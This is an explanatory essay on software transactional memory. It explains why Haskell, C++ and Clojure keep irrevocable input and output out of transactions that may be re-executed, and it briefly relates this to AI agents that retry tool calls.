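# Why software transactional memory forbids irrevocable actions, and what that implies for agents that retry

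## Transactions, re-execution and actions that cannot be undone

Software transactional memory (STM) is a technique for writing programs whose threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time) share memory. The programmer marks a block of code as a transaction, and a library or runtime system (software that runs underneath the program) makes the block's reads and writes take effect as a whole or not at all. It usually does this by running the block tentatively and running it again if another thread has interfered. This works well for code that touches only memory, but it is hazardous for code that sends an email or moves money, because the runtime cannot undo those actions.

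STM is an alternative to locks, which a thread uses to keep other threads away from a piece of data while it works. *Composable Memory Transactions* (Harris, Marlow and colleagues, 2005) describes an STM built into the programming language Haskell and illustrates the problem with locks using two lookup tables. Each table locks itself correctly during an insertion or a deletion, but a programmer cannot use these operations alone to move an item between the tables without letting other threads see a moment when the item is in neither. If the tables expose their locks, callers can deadlock, each waiting for a lock that another holds. With transactions, the programmer puts the deletion and the insertion in one atomic block, and the runtime keeps other threads from seeing the state between them.

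Transactions come from databases. Harris, Larus and Rajwar (2010), in *Transactional Memory*, define a transaction as a sequence of actions that looks indivisible and instantaneous from outside. A commit makes the transaction's tentative changes permanent and visible to others. An abort ends one attempt at the transaction and discards its tentative changes, and by the textbook's definition a failed action may not "leave behind evidence that it executed". Re-execution means running the transaction again after a failed attempt. Haskell's `retry` operation is only one of several causes of re-execution. A program uses it to abandon its current attempt and wait until another thread changes something the attempt has read.

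### Optimistic execution

In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) proposed managing concurrent access to databases without locks, arguing that the conflicts locks prevent seldom happen. If two processes each work on one object at a time, picked at random from n objects, they need a lock at most about once in n transactions. The method is called "optimistic" because it assumes no conflict will occur, checks afterwards, and starts over if there was one.

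School of Haskell's tutorial *Software transactional memory* explains how the same method works for memory. When a transaction starts, the runtime gives its thread an empty log and takes no locks. Writes go to the log, not to the shared variable. A read first checks the log for an earlier write to that variable. If there is none, it takes the value from memory and records it in the log. Meanwhile, other threads run their own transactions on the same variables.

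At the end of the block, the runtime validates the transaction by comparing every value the transaction read from memory with the value there now. If they all match, the runtime copies the logged writes into memory. It performs the check and the copying as one indivisible step. If any value differs, it aborts the attempt, empties the log and runs the block again from the start. Rerunning the block uses some computing time but does no other damage, because the failed attempt's writes never left the log.

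Some STM systems instead write directly to memory and keep the old values so that an abort can restore them. Both designs depend on the runtime keeping a spare copy of whatever the transaction changes, and these copies cover only memory.

Kung and Robinson had already seen that output needs separate treatment. Their scheme leaves reads unrestricted but treats returning a query's result as a write, so the system can't return the result until validation has shown it to be correct.

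### The missile example

The standard illustration of what goes wrong is a line of code from Harris and colleagues:

`atomic { if (n>k) then launch_missiles(); S2 }`

Here `n` and `k` are shared variables and `S2` stands for the rest of the block. Suppose that `n` is 5 and `k` is 8, and that a second thread changes both in a single transaction, to 1 and 3. At no time is `n` greater than `k`, so the missiles should stay where they are. The threads can nevertheless interleave like this:

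| Step | Thread A | Thread B | `n`, `k` in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads `n`, logs 5 | | 5, 8 |
| 2 | | commits `n` = 1, `k` = 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | reads `k`, logs 3 | | 1, 3 |
| 4 | finds 5 > 3 and launches | | 1, 3 |
| 5 | fails validation (logged `n` is 5, memory holds 1) and aborts | | 1, 3 |
| 6 | runs again, finds 1 < 3, commits without launching | | 1, 3 |

Validation caught the mismatch, and the transaction that committed was correct, but validation ran only after the missiles had been launched.

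The same line can also launch twice. Suppose `n` is 9 and `k` is 4, so the programmer wants a launch. Thread A reads both values, launches, and goes on to `S2`. Before it finishes, thread B lowers `k` to 3. Thread A's validation fails, so it starts over, finds that 9 is greater than 3, and launches a second salvo.

The second salvo and the launch in the table are different harms. The second salvo is a duplicate effect, a repeat of an action that should have happened once. The launch in the table happened only once, but it came from an aborted attempt and should not have happened at all.

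Textbooks use the term "zombie" for an attempt like thread A's in the table, which has read inconsistent values but is still running. Harris, Larus and Rajwar describe a zombie that reads 0 from one variable and 10 from another, then loops for as long as the two differ, so it never reaches the validation that would end it. Some runtimes prevent zombies by guaranteeing opacity, which means that even an attempt that will later abort sees only values that were all current at the same moment. Under opacity, thread A could not have read 5 and then 3.

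Opacity does not make the launch safe, though. If `n` is again 9 and `k` is 4, thread A can read both and launch before thread B raises `k` to 12. Thread A then aborts, runs again, finds that 9 is less than 12, and commits without launching. This time the launch was based on values that were current together. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the programmer wanted, but the attempt that committed did not include it. The harm comes from acting in an attempt that never commits, and acting on inconsistent values is the worst case.

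A transaction can abort even when no second thread is involved. In the 2006 mailing-list thread *SimonPJ and Tim Harris explain STM*, Cale Gibbard sketched a transaction that launches missiles, checks the number the launch returns, and calls `retry` if it is below 5. He remarked that rolling back is unlikely to bring the missiles back, and that running the block again may launch more. Jason Dagit gave a more ordinary example in the same discussion, a method that prints a line to the console inside an atomic block and so prints it once per attempt. The programmer can move the printing before the block, but the line may still repeat if another method calls this one inside a larger transaction, since that transaction may also run again.

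Both harms occur in working systems. GHC, the Haskell compiler, includes a function that runs an input or output action inside a transaction, which Haskell's types otherwise prevent. GHC's developers call using it "a highly dangerous thing to do". They warn that the runtime will often run a transaction several times, and that the transaction may have seen an inconsistent view of memory when the action runs. They also describe a hazard that the missile example leaves out. The runtime can abort the transaction partway through the action, skipping the code that would have released a file or a lock, which is likely to cause random deadlocks.

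### What idempotence cures

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. *I/O Operations Within Transactions* proposes as a rough rule that rollback requires every operation in a transaction to be idempotent, and describes input and output as the prototypical non-idempotent operations.

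Engineers can often make an operation idempotent by attaching an identifier to it. If the order is "launch salvo 17" and the launcher ignores any number it has already received, re-executing the order fires nothing new. The program must choose the identifier before the transaction begins, because a number generated inside the block could differ on each attempt, and the launcher would then fire again.

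Idempotence prevents the second salvo because the launcher ignores a repeated order. It doesn't prevent the launch in the table, where the launcher received only one order. Idempotence ensures that repeated executions have the same effect as one, but in that case even a single execution needed to have no effect.

Re-execution may also perform the action with different contents. Suppose a first attempt charges a customer £50, another thread then commits a price cut to £45, and the second attempt charges £45 under the same identifier. A payment service that ignores repeated identifiers will keep the £50 charge, although the price in the committed transaction is £45. If the second attempt uses a new identifier instead, the service will charge the customer both amounts.

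How many duplicates to expect without idempotence is a short calculation. Suppose that each attempt sends an email, and that the runtime then re-executes it with probability p, independently of what has happened before. The first attempt sends one email, and with probability p the whole process begins afresh, so the mean number of emails E satisfies E = 1 + pE. Hence

E = 1/(1 − p).

With p = 0.2, the mean is 1.25 emails per task, so 1,000 tasks send 1,250 emails on average, 250 of them extra. On average, 800 tasks send one email, 160 send two, 32 send three and 8 send four or more. At p = 0.5, the mean rises to 2 emails per task, or 2,000 in total.

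Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because conflicts cluster on busy data and long transactions. If half the tasks never conflict and the other half have p = 0.4, the average p over tasks is still 0.2, but the mean rises to about 1.33 and the surplus to 333. Kung and Robinson expected some transactions to fail validation repeatedly. Their remedy was to run such a transaction while barring all others from committing, which amounts to locking the whole database against writes.

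The formula also assumes that the attempt that finally commits sends the email. If it doesn't, every email sent by the earlier attempts is surplus, and idempotence prevents only those after the first.

### Irrevocable relative to a system

An irrevocable action is one whose effect the system cannot undo, so which actions are irrevocable depends on the system. Baugh and Zilles (2007), in *An Analysis of I/O And Syscalls In Critical Sections*, define side effects as changes for which the transactional memory provides neither conflict detection nor rollback. In their example, a transaction writes to a file and then aborts, but the change to the file remains.

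*xCalls* (Volos, Tack and colleagues, 2009) describes a library that makes file writes revocable. Before overwriting part of a file, the library saves the old contents, and if the transaction aborts, it writes them back. Without that saved copy, the same write of the same bytes to the same disk would be irrevocable. The library cannot take back a packet sent over a network, so it holds the packet until the transaction commits.

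Restoring the bytes also doesn't fully undo the write. The library keeps the program's other threads away from the file in the meantime, but a separate program could read the tentative contents and act on them. The restoration can fail too, for instance if the file is on a server that has become unreachable.

Baugh and Zilles adopt a classification by the database researchers Jim Gray and Andreas Reuter, who distinguished actions that the system can undo by itself, actions for which a programmer can supply a remedy, and "real" actions, for which no adequate remedy exists. Gray and Reuter's standard example of a real action is launching a missile. Printing a document would normally count as real too, but a programmer who does not mind a stray printout may treat it as harmless. Baugh and Zilles conclude that the boundary depends on what the programmer is willing to tolerate.

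The same questions arise for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses successive actions towards a goal. A tool call is an agent's request to outside software, such as a database write or a payment. Chen (2026) observes in *Cordon* that the usual interface for these calls has no commit or rollback for the whole task. Agents also re-execute steps. In LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, a step that resumes after an interruption starts again from its beginning. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) warns that a call that timed out may already have taken effect.

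## How Haskell's types keep input and output out of transactions

In Haskell, a program that launches missiles from inside a transaction does not compile. Every Haskell expression has a type, which describes the sort of value it produces, and the compiler's type checker rejects programs whose types don't fit together. Harris and colleagues gave transactions a different type from input and output so that the ordinary type checker would reject input or output inside a transaction.

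### Actions as values

In most languages, calling a printing function prints something. In Haskell, `putChar 'x'` is a value that describes printing the letter x, and nothing appears on the screen until the program performs it. `putChar` and its counterpart for reading a character have these types:

```haskell
putChar :: Char -> IO ()
getChar :: IO Char
```

The double colon means "has the type", and the arrow separates the argument's type from the result's type. A value of type `IO a` is an action that may do input or output when the program performs it, and then yields a result of type `a`, where `a` stands for any type. `getChar` yields a character. `putChar 'x'` has no useful result, so it yields the placeholder `()`.

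Because actions are values, a program can store one or pass it to a function without performing it. School of Haskell defines a function `nTimes` that takes a number and an action and returns an action that repeats the original that many times. Running a Haskell program means performing one action, called `main`, and any other action runs only if `main` runs it, directly or through another action. The keyword `do` joins several actions into a sequence.

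The types therefore show which functions can have effects. A function of type `Int -> Int` always returns the same answer for the same number and cannot print. A function of type `Int -> IO Int` returns an action, which may do anything. A function that performs a printing action has `IO` in its own type, and so does every function that performs that one, so the type checker can detect the effect from the types alone, however many functions lie in between.

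STM uses a second type, `STM a`, for actions that belong in a transaction. They work on transactional variables, which have the type `TVar a`. The main operations are:

```haskell
newTVar    :: a -> STM (TVar a)
writeTVar  :: TVar a -> a -> STM ()
readTVar   :: TVar a -> STM a
retry      :: STM a
orElse     :: STM a -> STM a -> STM a
atomically :: STM a -> IO a
```

The 2005 paper calls the last function `atomic`. It takes a transaction and turns it into an `IO` action that runs the transaction as a whole. This program, based on School of Haskell's bank account, compiles and prints 150:

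```haskell
import Control.Concurrent.STM

withdraw :: TVar Int -> Int -> STM ()
withdraw acc amount = do
  bal <- readTVar acc
  writeTVar acc (bal - amount)

main :: IO ()
main = do
  acc <- atomically (newTVar 200)
  atomically (withdraw acc 50)
  bal <- atomically (readTVar acc)
  print bal
```

This missile program, adapted from the same tutorial, does not compile:

```haskell
import Control.Concurrent.STM

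launchMissiles :: IO ()
launchMissiles = putStrLn "Zzzing!"

main :: IO ()
main = do
  n <- atomically (newTVar 9)
  k <- atomically (newTVar 4)
  atomically (do
    count <- readTVar n
    limit <- readTVar k
    if count > limit then launchMissiles else return ())
```

All the lines of a `do` block must be actions of the same kind. The inner block starts with `readTVar n`, an `STM` action, so its last line must be an `STM` action too. The type checker rejects `launchMissiles` because it has type `IO ()` where `STM ()` is expected. The rejection depends only on the type. Here `launchMissiles` only prints a word, and the checker would reject it even if it did nothing.

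The types also stop transactional actions from running directly in `IO`. The type checker rejects an `IO` block that puts `withdraw acc 10` directly after a printing action without wrapping it in `atomically`, so code can't accidentally access a balance stored in a transactional variable outside a transaction.

`atomically` turns an `STM` computation into an `IO` computation, but Harris and colleagues point out in a 2008 revision of their paper that no operation performs an `IO` computation inside a transaction. The guarantee depends on this absence. A transaction can still handle `launchMissiles` as data, and can even return it for the program to perform after the commit, because the value describes a launch without performing it.

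This separation places little burden on Haskell programmers because most Haskell code is pure, meaning that it has no effects, and both kinds of action can call it freely. The runtime also doesn't need to log what pure code does, since there is nothing to roll back. The burden is greater in languages where most functions change memory.

### A transaction as one step

The 2005 paper also defines the language formally, by listing every step that a program can take. It uses two kinds of step, an outer one for whole programs and an inner one for the code inside a transaction:

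```text
outer:   P; Θ  --a-->  Q; Θ′
inner:   M; Θ   ==>    N; Θ′
```

`P` is the collection of running threads, and `Θ` (theta) is the heap, which holds the current value of each transactional variable. An outer step turns them into `Q` and `Θ′`. The label `a` records what someone outside the program could observe: `!c` if the program wrote the character `c`, `?c` if it read `c`, and nothing otherwise. An inner step takes a piece of transaction code `M` to its next form `N` and may change the heap. It has no label. (The full rules also keep a list of newly created variables, which matters only for exceptions.)

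| Code | Kind of step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `putChar c` | outer, label `!c` | `()` |
| `getChar` | outer, label `?c` | the character `c` |
| `readTVar r` | inner | the value of `r` in the heap |
| `writeTVar r v` | inner | a heap in which `r` holds `v` |
| `atomically M`, where `M` ends in a result | outer, no label | the result, with the heap that `M` produced |
| `atomically M`, where `M` ends in an exception | outer, no label | the exception, with the old values still in the heap |
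| `atomically M`, where `M` ends in `retry` | none | the thread cannot move |

When a thread runs `atomically (withdraw acc 50)` on an account holding 200, one inner step reads 200 and another writes 150. In the outer relation, the whole run is a single step from a heap where the balance is 200 to one where it is 150. Other threads also move by outer steps, so they can act before or after the withdrawal but never between its read and its write.

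The semantics has no rule for performing `putChar` or `getChar` inside a transaction, so a transaction that contained either could not proceed. The type checker rejects such programs.

These rules don't include logs, aborts or re-execution, which Harris and colleagues leave to the implementation. The rules allow `atomically M` to take its step if `M` can run to a result. A real runtime can't tell in advance whether `M` will reach a result or end in `retry`, or whether another thread will interfere, so it has to run `M` to find out. This is consistent with the rules as long as nobody can detect the failed runs. If `M` contains only memory operations, a failed run leaves behind only a log, which the runtime discards. If steps inside `M` could print, each failed run would add output that the rules don't account for.

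### The log, `retry` and `orElse`

In GHC's first implementation, the log had one entry for each variable the transaction had read or written. Each entry held a reference to the variable, its value at first access, and the value to store at commit. If the transaction had only read the variable, the two values were the same. Validation checked only whether the old value and the variable's current value were the same object in memory, which is quicker than comparing their contents.

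Haskell's `retry` uses the same log to wait. School of Haskell has a version of `withdraw` that refuses to overdraw the account. In slightly simplified form, it is:

```haskell
limitedWithdraw :: TVar Int -> Int -> STM ()
limitedWithdraw account amount = do
  balance <- readTVar account
  if balance >= amount
    then writeTVar account (balance - amount)
    else retry
```

If the balance is too low, rerunning the block immediately would only find the same balance. The log already lists the variables the attempt read, so the runtime validates the log, adds the thread to a waiting list on each of those variables, and puts the thread to sleep. When a later commit changes one of the variables, it wakes the thread, which validates its old log again. If the values have returned to what they were, the thread goes back to sleep. Otherwise, it reruns the block with a fresh log.

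The programmer doesn't have to specify what the thread is waiting for, or write code in the deposit to signal the waiting thread. But the number of attempts depends on what other threads do. If the account holds £100, the withdrawal is £103 and three separate deposits of £1 arrive, the block may run four times, once at the start and once after each deposit. If the block could email the customer before checking the balance, the customer might get four emails about one withdrawal.

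`retry` can also come from code that the caller has never seen. Harris and colleagues use a function `getR` that takes some units of a resource, or calls `retry` if there are too few. A transaction can take 3 units of one resource and then 7 of another:

```haskell
atomically (do { getR r1 3; getR r2 7 })
```

If the second resource is short, the runtime undoes the taking of the first 3 units. The caller doesn't need to know when `getR` waits. *Composable Memory Transactions* uses "composable" in this sense, and it works because the runtime can undo everything before a `retry`. If a missile launch replaced the first `getR`, whoever wrote the launch would need to know that nothing after it in any transaction would call `retry`.

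`orElse` combines two alternatives. It runs the first, and if that calls `retry`, it discards the first alternative's changes and runs the second. If both call `retry`, the thread waits for a change to any variable that either of them read. Suppose that a customer has £30 in account A and £100 in account B, and a program withdraws £50 from whichever can pay, trying A first:

```haskell
atomically (limitedWithdraw a 50 `orElse` limitedWithdraw b 50)
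```

The runtime gives each alternative its own nested log. It records writes only in that log, and for reads it checks the nested log first and then the logs around it. The attempt on A reads £30 and calls `retry`. The runtime discards any writes from that attempt and starts a new nested log for B, where the withdrawal succeeds. It then merges B's log into the outer one, and the transaction commits with £50 left in B.

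The 2008 revision corrects an oversight in the 2005 paper. The runtime can discard what the attempt on A wrote, but it has to keep the record of what that attempt read. Suppose another thread deposits £40 into A just before the commit. A now holds £70 and can cover the payment, so the decision to use B is out of date. Validation can detect this only if the runtime has kept the record that A held £30. *STM invariants and exceptions* (Harris, 2006) had already announced bug fixes for cases where, with many threads competing, the two alternatives might not appear to run against the same memory.

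Suppose each alternative could email the customer before checking the balance. The customer would be told of withdrawals from both A and B, although only the one from B happened. This would occur even with no second thread and a transaction that commits on its first attempt. `orElse` is a harder case than a conflict because a programmer might hope to make conflicts rare, but programs that use `orElse` routinely try an alternative and abandon it. Idempotence wouldn't help, since the email about A was sent only once.

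The paper gives a neat use of this. To find out whether `getR` would have to wait, a program can simply run it, and return `False` from the second alternative if it calls `retry`:

```haskell
nonBlockGetR r i =
  (do { getR r i; return True }) `orElse` return False
```

Running an operation to see whether it would work is a sound test only if a failed run changes nothing.

### Why reading is banned too

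The ban covers input as well as output, since `getChar` also has an `IO` type. Reading a character from the keyboard removes it from the input stream. Suppose a transaction could read a "y" or an "n" from the user before deleting a record. If the first attempt reads a "y" and a conflict then aborts it, the second attempt reads whatever the user typed next. The runtime can't put the "y" back, because its log covers only transactional variables.

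Tim Harris wrote in *SimonPJ and Tim Harris explain STM* that a library could, in principle, put consumed input back into a buffer after an abort, as he had tried in an earlier system for Java. He saw no such remedy for a transaction that prints a question and then waits for the answer. The user must see the question to answer it, but a transaction's intermediate state is supposed to be invisible from outside while it runs. Harris concluded that such a block "does not make sense".

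The ban also covers some actions that are not irrevocable. Even reading an ordinary mutable variable, of type `IORef a`, is an `IO` action. The runtime keeps no log for these variables, so it could not detect conflicts over them or restore their old values. The types separate effects that the transaction log covers from all others, including some harmless ones. A programmer who wants one of these harmless actions must perform it before or after the transaction.

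### Infinite loops

The types say nothing about whether a transaction finishes. Harris and colleagues give an example, shown here with two slips in the printed code corrected:

```haskell
f :: Integer -> Bool
f x = if x == 0 then True else f (x - 1)

foo = atomically (do
  x <- readTVar v
  y <- readTVar w
  if f (x - y) then ... else ...)
```

The function `f` counts down to zero, so it finishes only if it starts at zero or above. Suppose the program always keeps `v` at least as large as `w`, and that `v` is 2 and `w` is 1 when `foo` reads `v`. Another thread then commits new values, 5 for `v` and 4 for `w`, before `foo` reads `w`. `foo` therefore calls `f` on 2 − 4, or −2, and `f` counts down forever because Haskell's `Integer` has no lowest value. The attempt is now a zombie and will never reach validation.

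The 2005 fix was in the scheduler, the part of the runtime that decides which thread runs next. Before switching to a thread in the middle of a transaction, the scheduler validates the transaction's log. If the transaction can no longer commit, the scheduler sends the thread back to the start of the block.

GHC still works in much this way. A note for the runtime's source code, circulated in *6 commits* by the project's merging program, Marge Bot (2024), describes two kinds of check. After a transaction has run, validation must never accept inconsistent reads, but it may reject consistent ones because that makes it faster. The runtime also validates a running transaction each time its thread returns to the scheduler. This check may err either way, because all it can do is end an attempt early. According to the note, it is necessary because zombies like the one above would otherwise run forever.

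The check works only if the thread returns to the scheduler. In 2008, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Where STM is unstable at the moment* said that the runtime could stop a looping transaction only if the transaction was allocating memory. Validation also can't help if a transaction loops on consistent values, because the fault is then in the program itself.

The fix for zombie transactions caused a new problem. In the 2005 design, a transaction could force another to abort only by committing. GHC's *STM*, a report on the compiler's bug tracker, describes a later version in which transactions could abort each other without committing. The test program filled a shared table with 100,000 entries and had two threads read the whole table at once. Neither thread wrote anything, so their reads didn't conflict, yet the program took unreasonably long and on some machines might never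 finish. The check during the run locked each variable it examined and counted a lock held by another thread's check as a conflict, so the two readers kept aborting each other. A change in the same 2024 batch made the check work without locks and stopped it from counting a locked variable as a failure.

The bug shows that a low chance of conflict doesn't make it safe to allow even a small, rare effect inside a transaction. The runtime re-executed transactions repeatedly when there were no conflicts at all, and even now it may sometimes reject a transaction whose reads were all still valid. Programmers can't tell from the code how many times a transaction will run. The person who reported the bug had to find out by experiment, using the function `unsafePerformIO` to print a line from inside the transaction at every attempt.

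### Exceptions

A transaction can also end by throwing an exception, Haskell's way of signalling an error. If nothing inside the transaction catches the exception, the runtime aborts the attempt, discards its writes and passes the exception on to the surrounding `IO` code. It does not run the transaction again. The exception can carry a value with it, as in this example, adapted from the 2005 paper:

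```haskell
atomically (do
  old <- readTVar title
  writeTVar title "Draft"
  if length old >= 10
    then ...
    else throw (AssertionFailed old))
```

If the old title is shorter than ten characters, no other thread ever reads "Draft", but the surrounding code receives the old title inside the exception. That code can then print the title or send it to someone, so an attempt that never committed can still have an effect outside the program.

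Harris and colleagues considered the objection that an aborted transaction should not leak even the values it read. They rejected it, arguing that debugging is almost impossible when an error report contains no clues. Their most important safeguard is that the runtime validates the log before passing on an exception. If the reads were inconsistent, the error may not be real, so the runtime discards the exception and runs the block again. The surrounding code therefore receives only an exception based on values that were current together, and any I/O it then performs happens outside any transaction. I think I/O that responds to a failure should wait, as it does here, until the failure is certain.

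Suppose a transaction takes an item from a queue and throws an exception while processing it, and a handler inside the transaction catches the exception and carries on with something else. Under the 2005 rules, the item stayed off the queue unless the programmer wrote code to put it back. Harris changed this in 2006. Before starting the handler, the runtime now undoes everything the failed part did but keeps the transaction's earlier changes. Here too, the runtime can clean up automatically because the failed part changed only transactional variables.

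### The escape hatch

GHC does supply a function from `IO` to `STM`:

```haskell
unsafeIOToSTM :: IO a -> STM a
```

Its definition is a single line, visible in a documentation change by Martin, in *base*, GHC's core library:

```haskell
unsafeIOToSTM (IO m) = STM m
```

The function changes an action's type from `IO` to `STM`. Its definition can be this short because GHC represents both kinds of action in the same way internally. Only the type checker keeps them apart, so once a program has passed the checker, nothing at run time stops a converted action from performing input or output inside a transaction.

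GHC's developers call `unsafeIOToSTM` highly dangerous because the runtime may repeat the action, run it after inconsistent reads, or abort it partway without cleaning up. The last hazard makes even printing dangerous. Haskell reads and writes files and the console through objects called handles, and a thread locks a handle while using it. If the runtime aborts the action between locking and unlocking, the handle stays locked, and the next thread that tries to print may wait forever. The documentation therefore warns against any input or output that uses handles, which includes printing debugging messages, even if repeating them would be harmless.

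The same hazard troubled a programmer building a library to save transactional variables to permanent storage. In the forum thread *Is unsafeIOToSTM ever safe?*, the programmer reported that, of all the restrictions on the function, this was the hardest one to show the library obeyed. A careful author can plan for repetition and inconsistent reads, but it is much harder to write code that can stop at any instant without a chance to clean up.

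`unsafePerformIO`, the function from the bug report, also lets input and output into transactions. Its type is `IO a -> a`, so it makes an action look like a pure value, which any transaction may use. The action runs when the program first needs the value, which may be in the middle of a transaction. GHC's documentation refers readers to the same three hazards. It also warns about the reverse, calling `atomically` inside `unsafePerformIO`. The type checker allows this, but if a transaction needs the resulting value, one transaction starts inside another and the runtime throws an exception.

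A programmer is unlikely to use `unsafeIOToSTM` by accident. Haskell's ordinary transaction library, *Control.Monad.STM*, does not include it in its documented interface. It comes from a lower-level module that GHC's developers mark as "Unsafe" and say is not meant for the general public. In a stricter mode called Safe Haskell, the compiler rejects any program that imports a module with that mark. Outside that mode, the ban depends on programmers not using the unsafe functions, though a reviewer can search the code for their names.

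## Enforcing the ban in languages without effect types

In C++, a function that takes a whole number and returns another has the same type whether it only does arithmetic or also launches missiles, so the compiler can't use ordinary types to keep irrevocable actions out of transactions the way Haskell's compiler does. The first C++ specification for transactions added a mark to function types so that the compiler could check for such actions. The latest one has only a written rule, which compilers don't have to enforce. Clojure can check for irrevocable actions while the program runs.

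### Compile-time checking in C++

ISO's *Technical Specification for C++ Extensions for Transactional Memory* (2015) defines trial features that compilers may offer but that are not part of the C++ standard. It provides synchronized blocks, which may contain any operation, and atomic blocks, which the runtime must be able to abort at any moment. The compiler therefore rejects any operation in an atomic block that the runtime could not undo.

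Luchangco, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Transactional Memory Support for C++*, the proposal behind the specification, call an operation "transaction-unsafe" if an atomic block may not contain it. Input and output are unsafe, and so are taking a lock and reading a `volatile` variable (one that something outside the program may change). A function is unsafe if it contains an unsafe operation or calls an unsafe function. Programmers can declare a function `transaction_safe`, which becomes part of its type, and the compiler then checks its body. The missile program looks like this:

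```cpp
int n = 9, k = 4;

void launch_missiles() { printf("Zzzing!"); }

void check() {
  atomic_noexcept {
    if (n > k) launch_missiles();
  }
}
```

The compiler rejects `check` because `launch_missiles` prints. The keyword `atomic_noexcept` is one of three for atomic blocks, which differ in how they handle an exception that leaves the block. *Proposed API for Reduced TM Support in C++*, by Boehm, Luchangco and colleagues, explains that `atomic_cancel` undoes the block's changes to memory, `atomic_commit` keeps them, and `atomic_noexcept` treats the exception as an error.

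C++ compilers usually process one source file at a time, and a linker then joins the results. Suppose one file has an atomic block that calls `foo`, and another file defines `foo` with a `printf` inside. Under the 2014 design, if the files' shared header doesn't declare whether `foo` is safe, both files compile and the linker reports the error. If the header declares `foo` safe, the file that defines `foo` fails to compile. If the header declares `foo` unsafe, the file with the atomic block fails to compile.

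Synchronized blocks behave as if they all shared one lock. Luchangco and colleagues give the example of a block that prints two account balances and their total, which an atomic block could not do. The runtime may start such a block optimistically, but it serialises the block before the first irrevocable action, so that the block finishes alone and cannot abort. Zardoshti, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Transactional Memory Support in C++*, object that programmers cannot tell when or whether the runtime will serialise a block. According to cppreference's *Transactional memory (TM TS)*, calling an unmarked function may force the block to hold a lock even if the function is harmless.

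### How the marks spread

Haskell's `IO` mark spreads upwards, from a function to its callers. The C++ mark, which means that a function is safe, spreads downwards from the atomic block to every function it calls, directly or indirectly. If a programmer later adds a line of logging to one of these functions, that function stops being safe, and so does every function above it in the call chain.

Zardoshti and colleagues call the burden significant for programs with several source files and impossible to meet for programs that use closed-source libraries, whose code the programmer cannot change. The 2014 proposal was meant to reduce it by treating most unmarked functions as safe unless the compiler or linker found otherwise. Zardoshti and colleagues report that by 2019 compilers inferred safety only for templates, the patterns from which they generate functions.

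Vyas, Liu and Spear (2013), in *Transactionalizing Legacy Code*, tried the marks on memcached, a program of about 7,400 lines that keeps web data in memory. They used the compiler GCC, which followed a 2012 draft of the specification in which synchronized blocks were called "relaxed transactions". They replaced the lock on memcached's main table with atomic transactions and followed the compiler's errors from function to function. They marked only three functions and one function pointer (a variable that holds a function to call) as safe, and ended with 10 atomic transactions and 14 relaxed ones.

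They found this work "tedious, but not particularly thought-intensive", because each error showed them where to look next. They also added 23 marks of another kind, which only help relaxed transactions avoid unnecessary serialising. The compiler did not indicate where those belonged, so finding the right places was much harder.

Many of the functions that GCC rejected did nothing irrevocable. GCC treated `strlen`, which counts the characters in a piece of text, as unsafe because the library's version used hand-written machine-level code. It also rejected assertions, which print a message and stop the program if a condition that should always be true is false, because the message counts as output, even though a correct program never prints it. When Vyas and colleagues removed the assertions, two more functions became safe and one more transaction could be atomic.

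Every version of memcached with transactions ran more slowly than the original with locks, and the version tuned to use more atomic transactions was slower than the untuned one. Vyas and colleagues still valued the check, because with it they could be sure that no atomic transaction would force the others to stop. They write that without it they would never have known that so many library calls were unsafe.

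### A run-time check in Clojure

Clojure, a language that runs on the Java platform, has STM built in. Its transactional variables are called refs, and a transaction is a block that begins with `dosync`. Clojure's *Refs and Transactions* advises programmers to avoid input and output in transactions because the runtime will re-execute them. It also recommends a guard called `io!`. As ClojureDocs defines it, an `io!` block throws an exception if it runs inside a transaction, and otherwise runs its contents normally. The missile program with a guard is:

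```clojure
(def n (ref 9))
(def k (ref 4))

(defn launch-missiles []
  (io! "A launch cannot be undone"
    (println "Zzzing!")))

(dosync
  (when (> @n @k)
    (launch-missiles)))
```

This throws an exception with the message "A launch cannot be undone". It doesn't print "Zzzing!", because the guard runs first. If `k` were 12, the transaction would commit without reaching the guard. Clojure accepts a transaction with a forbidden action on a branch that never runs, while the C++ check would reject it. But a Clojure program can pass all its tests and then fail the first time the branch runs in real use.

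The guard also protects only code that someone has wrapped in it. If `launch-missiles` called `println` directly, the transaction would print once per attempt without warning. *Use of io!* (Kamau, 2013) started a mailing-list discussion in which Sean Corfield found only four functions in Clojure and its contributed libraries that used the guard. Two make a thread wait for other work, and two start a database transaction. The database library's functions for inserting and updating records had no guard, although Corfield thought they should.

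Another participant, Gary Trakhman, opposed any facility that would stop him from doing something potentially useful. He suggested that `io!` might suit applications better than libraries. But if library authors leave it out, nothing stops an application's transactions from calling a library function that prints or writes to a database, unless the application's programmers wrap each call themselves.

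### From a compile-time check to a written rule

At a 2013 meeting in Chicago, members of the C++ committee questioned whether static checking, which is done before the program runs, was worth a new keyword and a change to function types. C++ needed both only for this check. According to Luchangco and colleagues, committee member Herb Sutter noted that the committee had usually done without static checks when faced with such a choice. Most of the study group on transactional memory wanted to keep the check, partly because it helped programmers convert existing programs, as it had with memcached.

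The specification then failed to spread, and in 2019 GCC was still the only major compiler to support it. Zardoshti and colleagues describe a stalemate in which compiler makers wanted evidence that the feature worked, programmers wanted a standard before investing in it, and standards bodies wanted to see it succeed in production software.

In *Transactional Memory Lite Support in C++* (2021), Spear, Boehm and colleagues proposed a simpler design with one kind of block, written `atomic do { ... }`. They decided not to make compilers reject forbidden operations, because a programmer may know that those operations never run. For example, they may be on a branch that no transaction takes, like the failure message of an assertion in memcached.

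They also dropped the guarantee that a transaction could call functions from separately compiled files. Software transactions generally need a second copy of each function, in which every memory access goes through the STM library. A file compiled without transaction support lacks these copies. Providing them might change the conventions that let separately compiled code work together. It might also change the type system, making transaction safety what Spear and colleagues call a "viral" property.

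The objection about branches applies equally to Haskell, whose type checker rejects a missile launch in a transaction even on a branch that never runs. But Haskell programmers already use `IO` types for all input and output, whereas C++ programmers would have had to annotate a large body of existing code just for transactions.

The 2021 proposal requires every compiler to support a minimum set of operations in transactions, including arithmetic, ordinary memory access and much of the standard library. The effect of anything else is "implementation-defined", meaning that each compiler's makers decide what happens and document it. One compiler could reject the missile program. Another could run every atomic block under a single lock, so that the block would run, and launch the missiles, only once. The prototype by Spear and colleagues serialises all transactions before a forbidden instruction.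 The proposal encourages compilers to warn about such instructions but does not require it.

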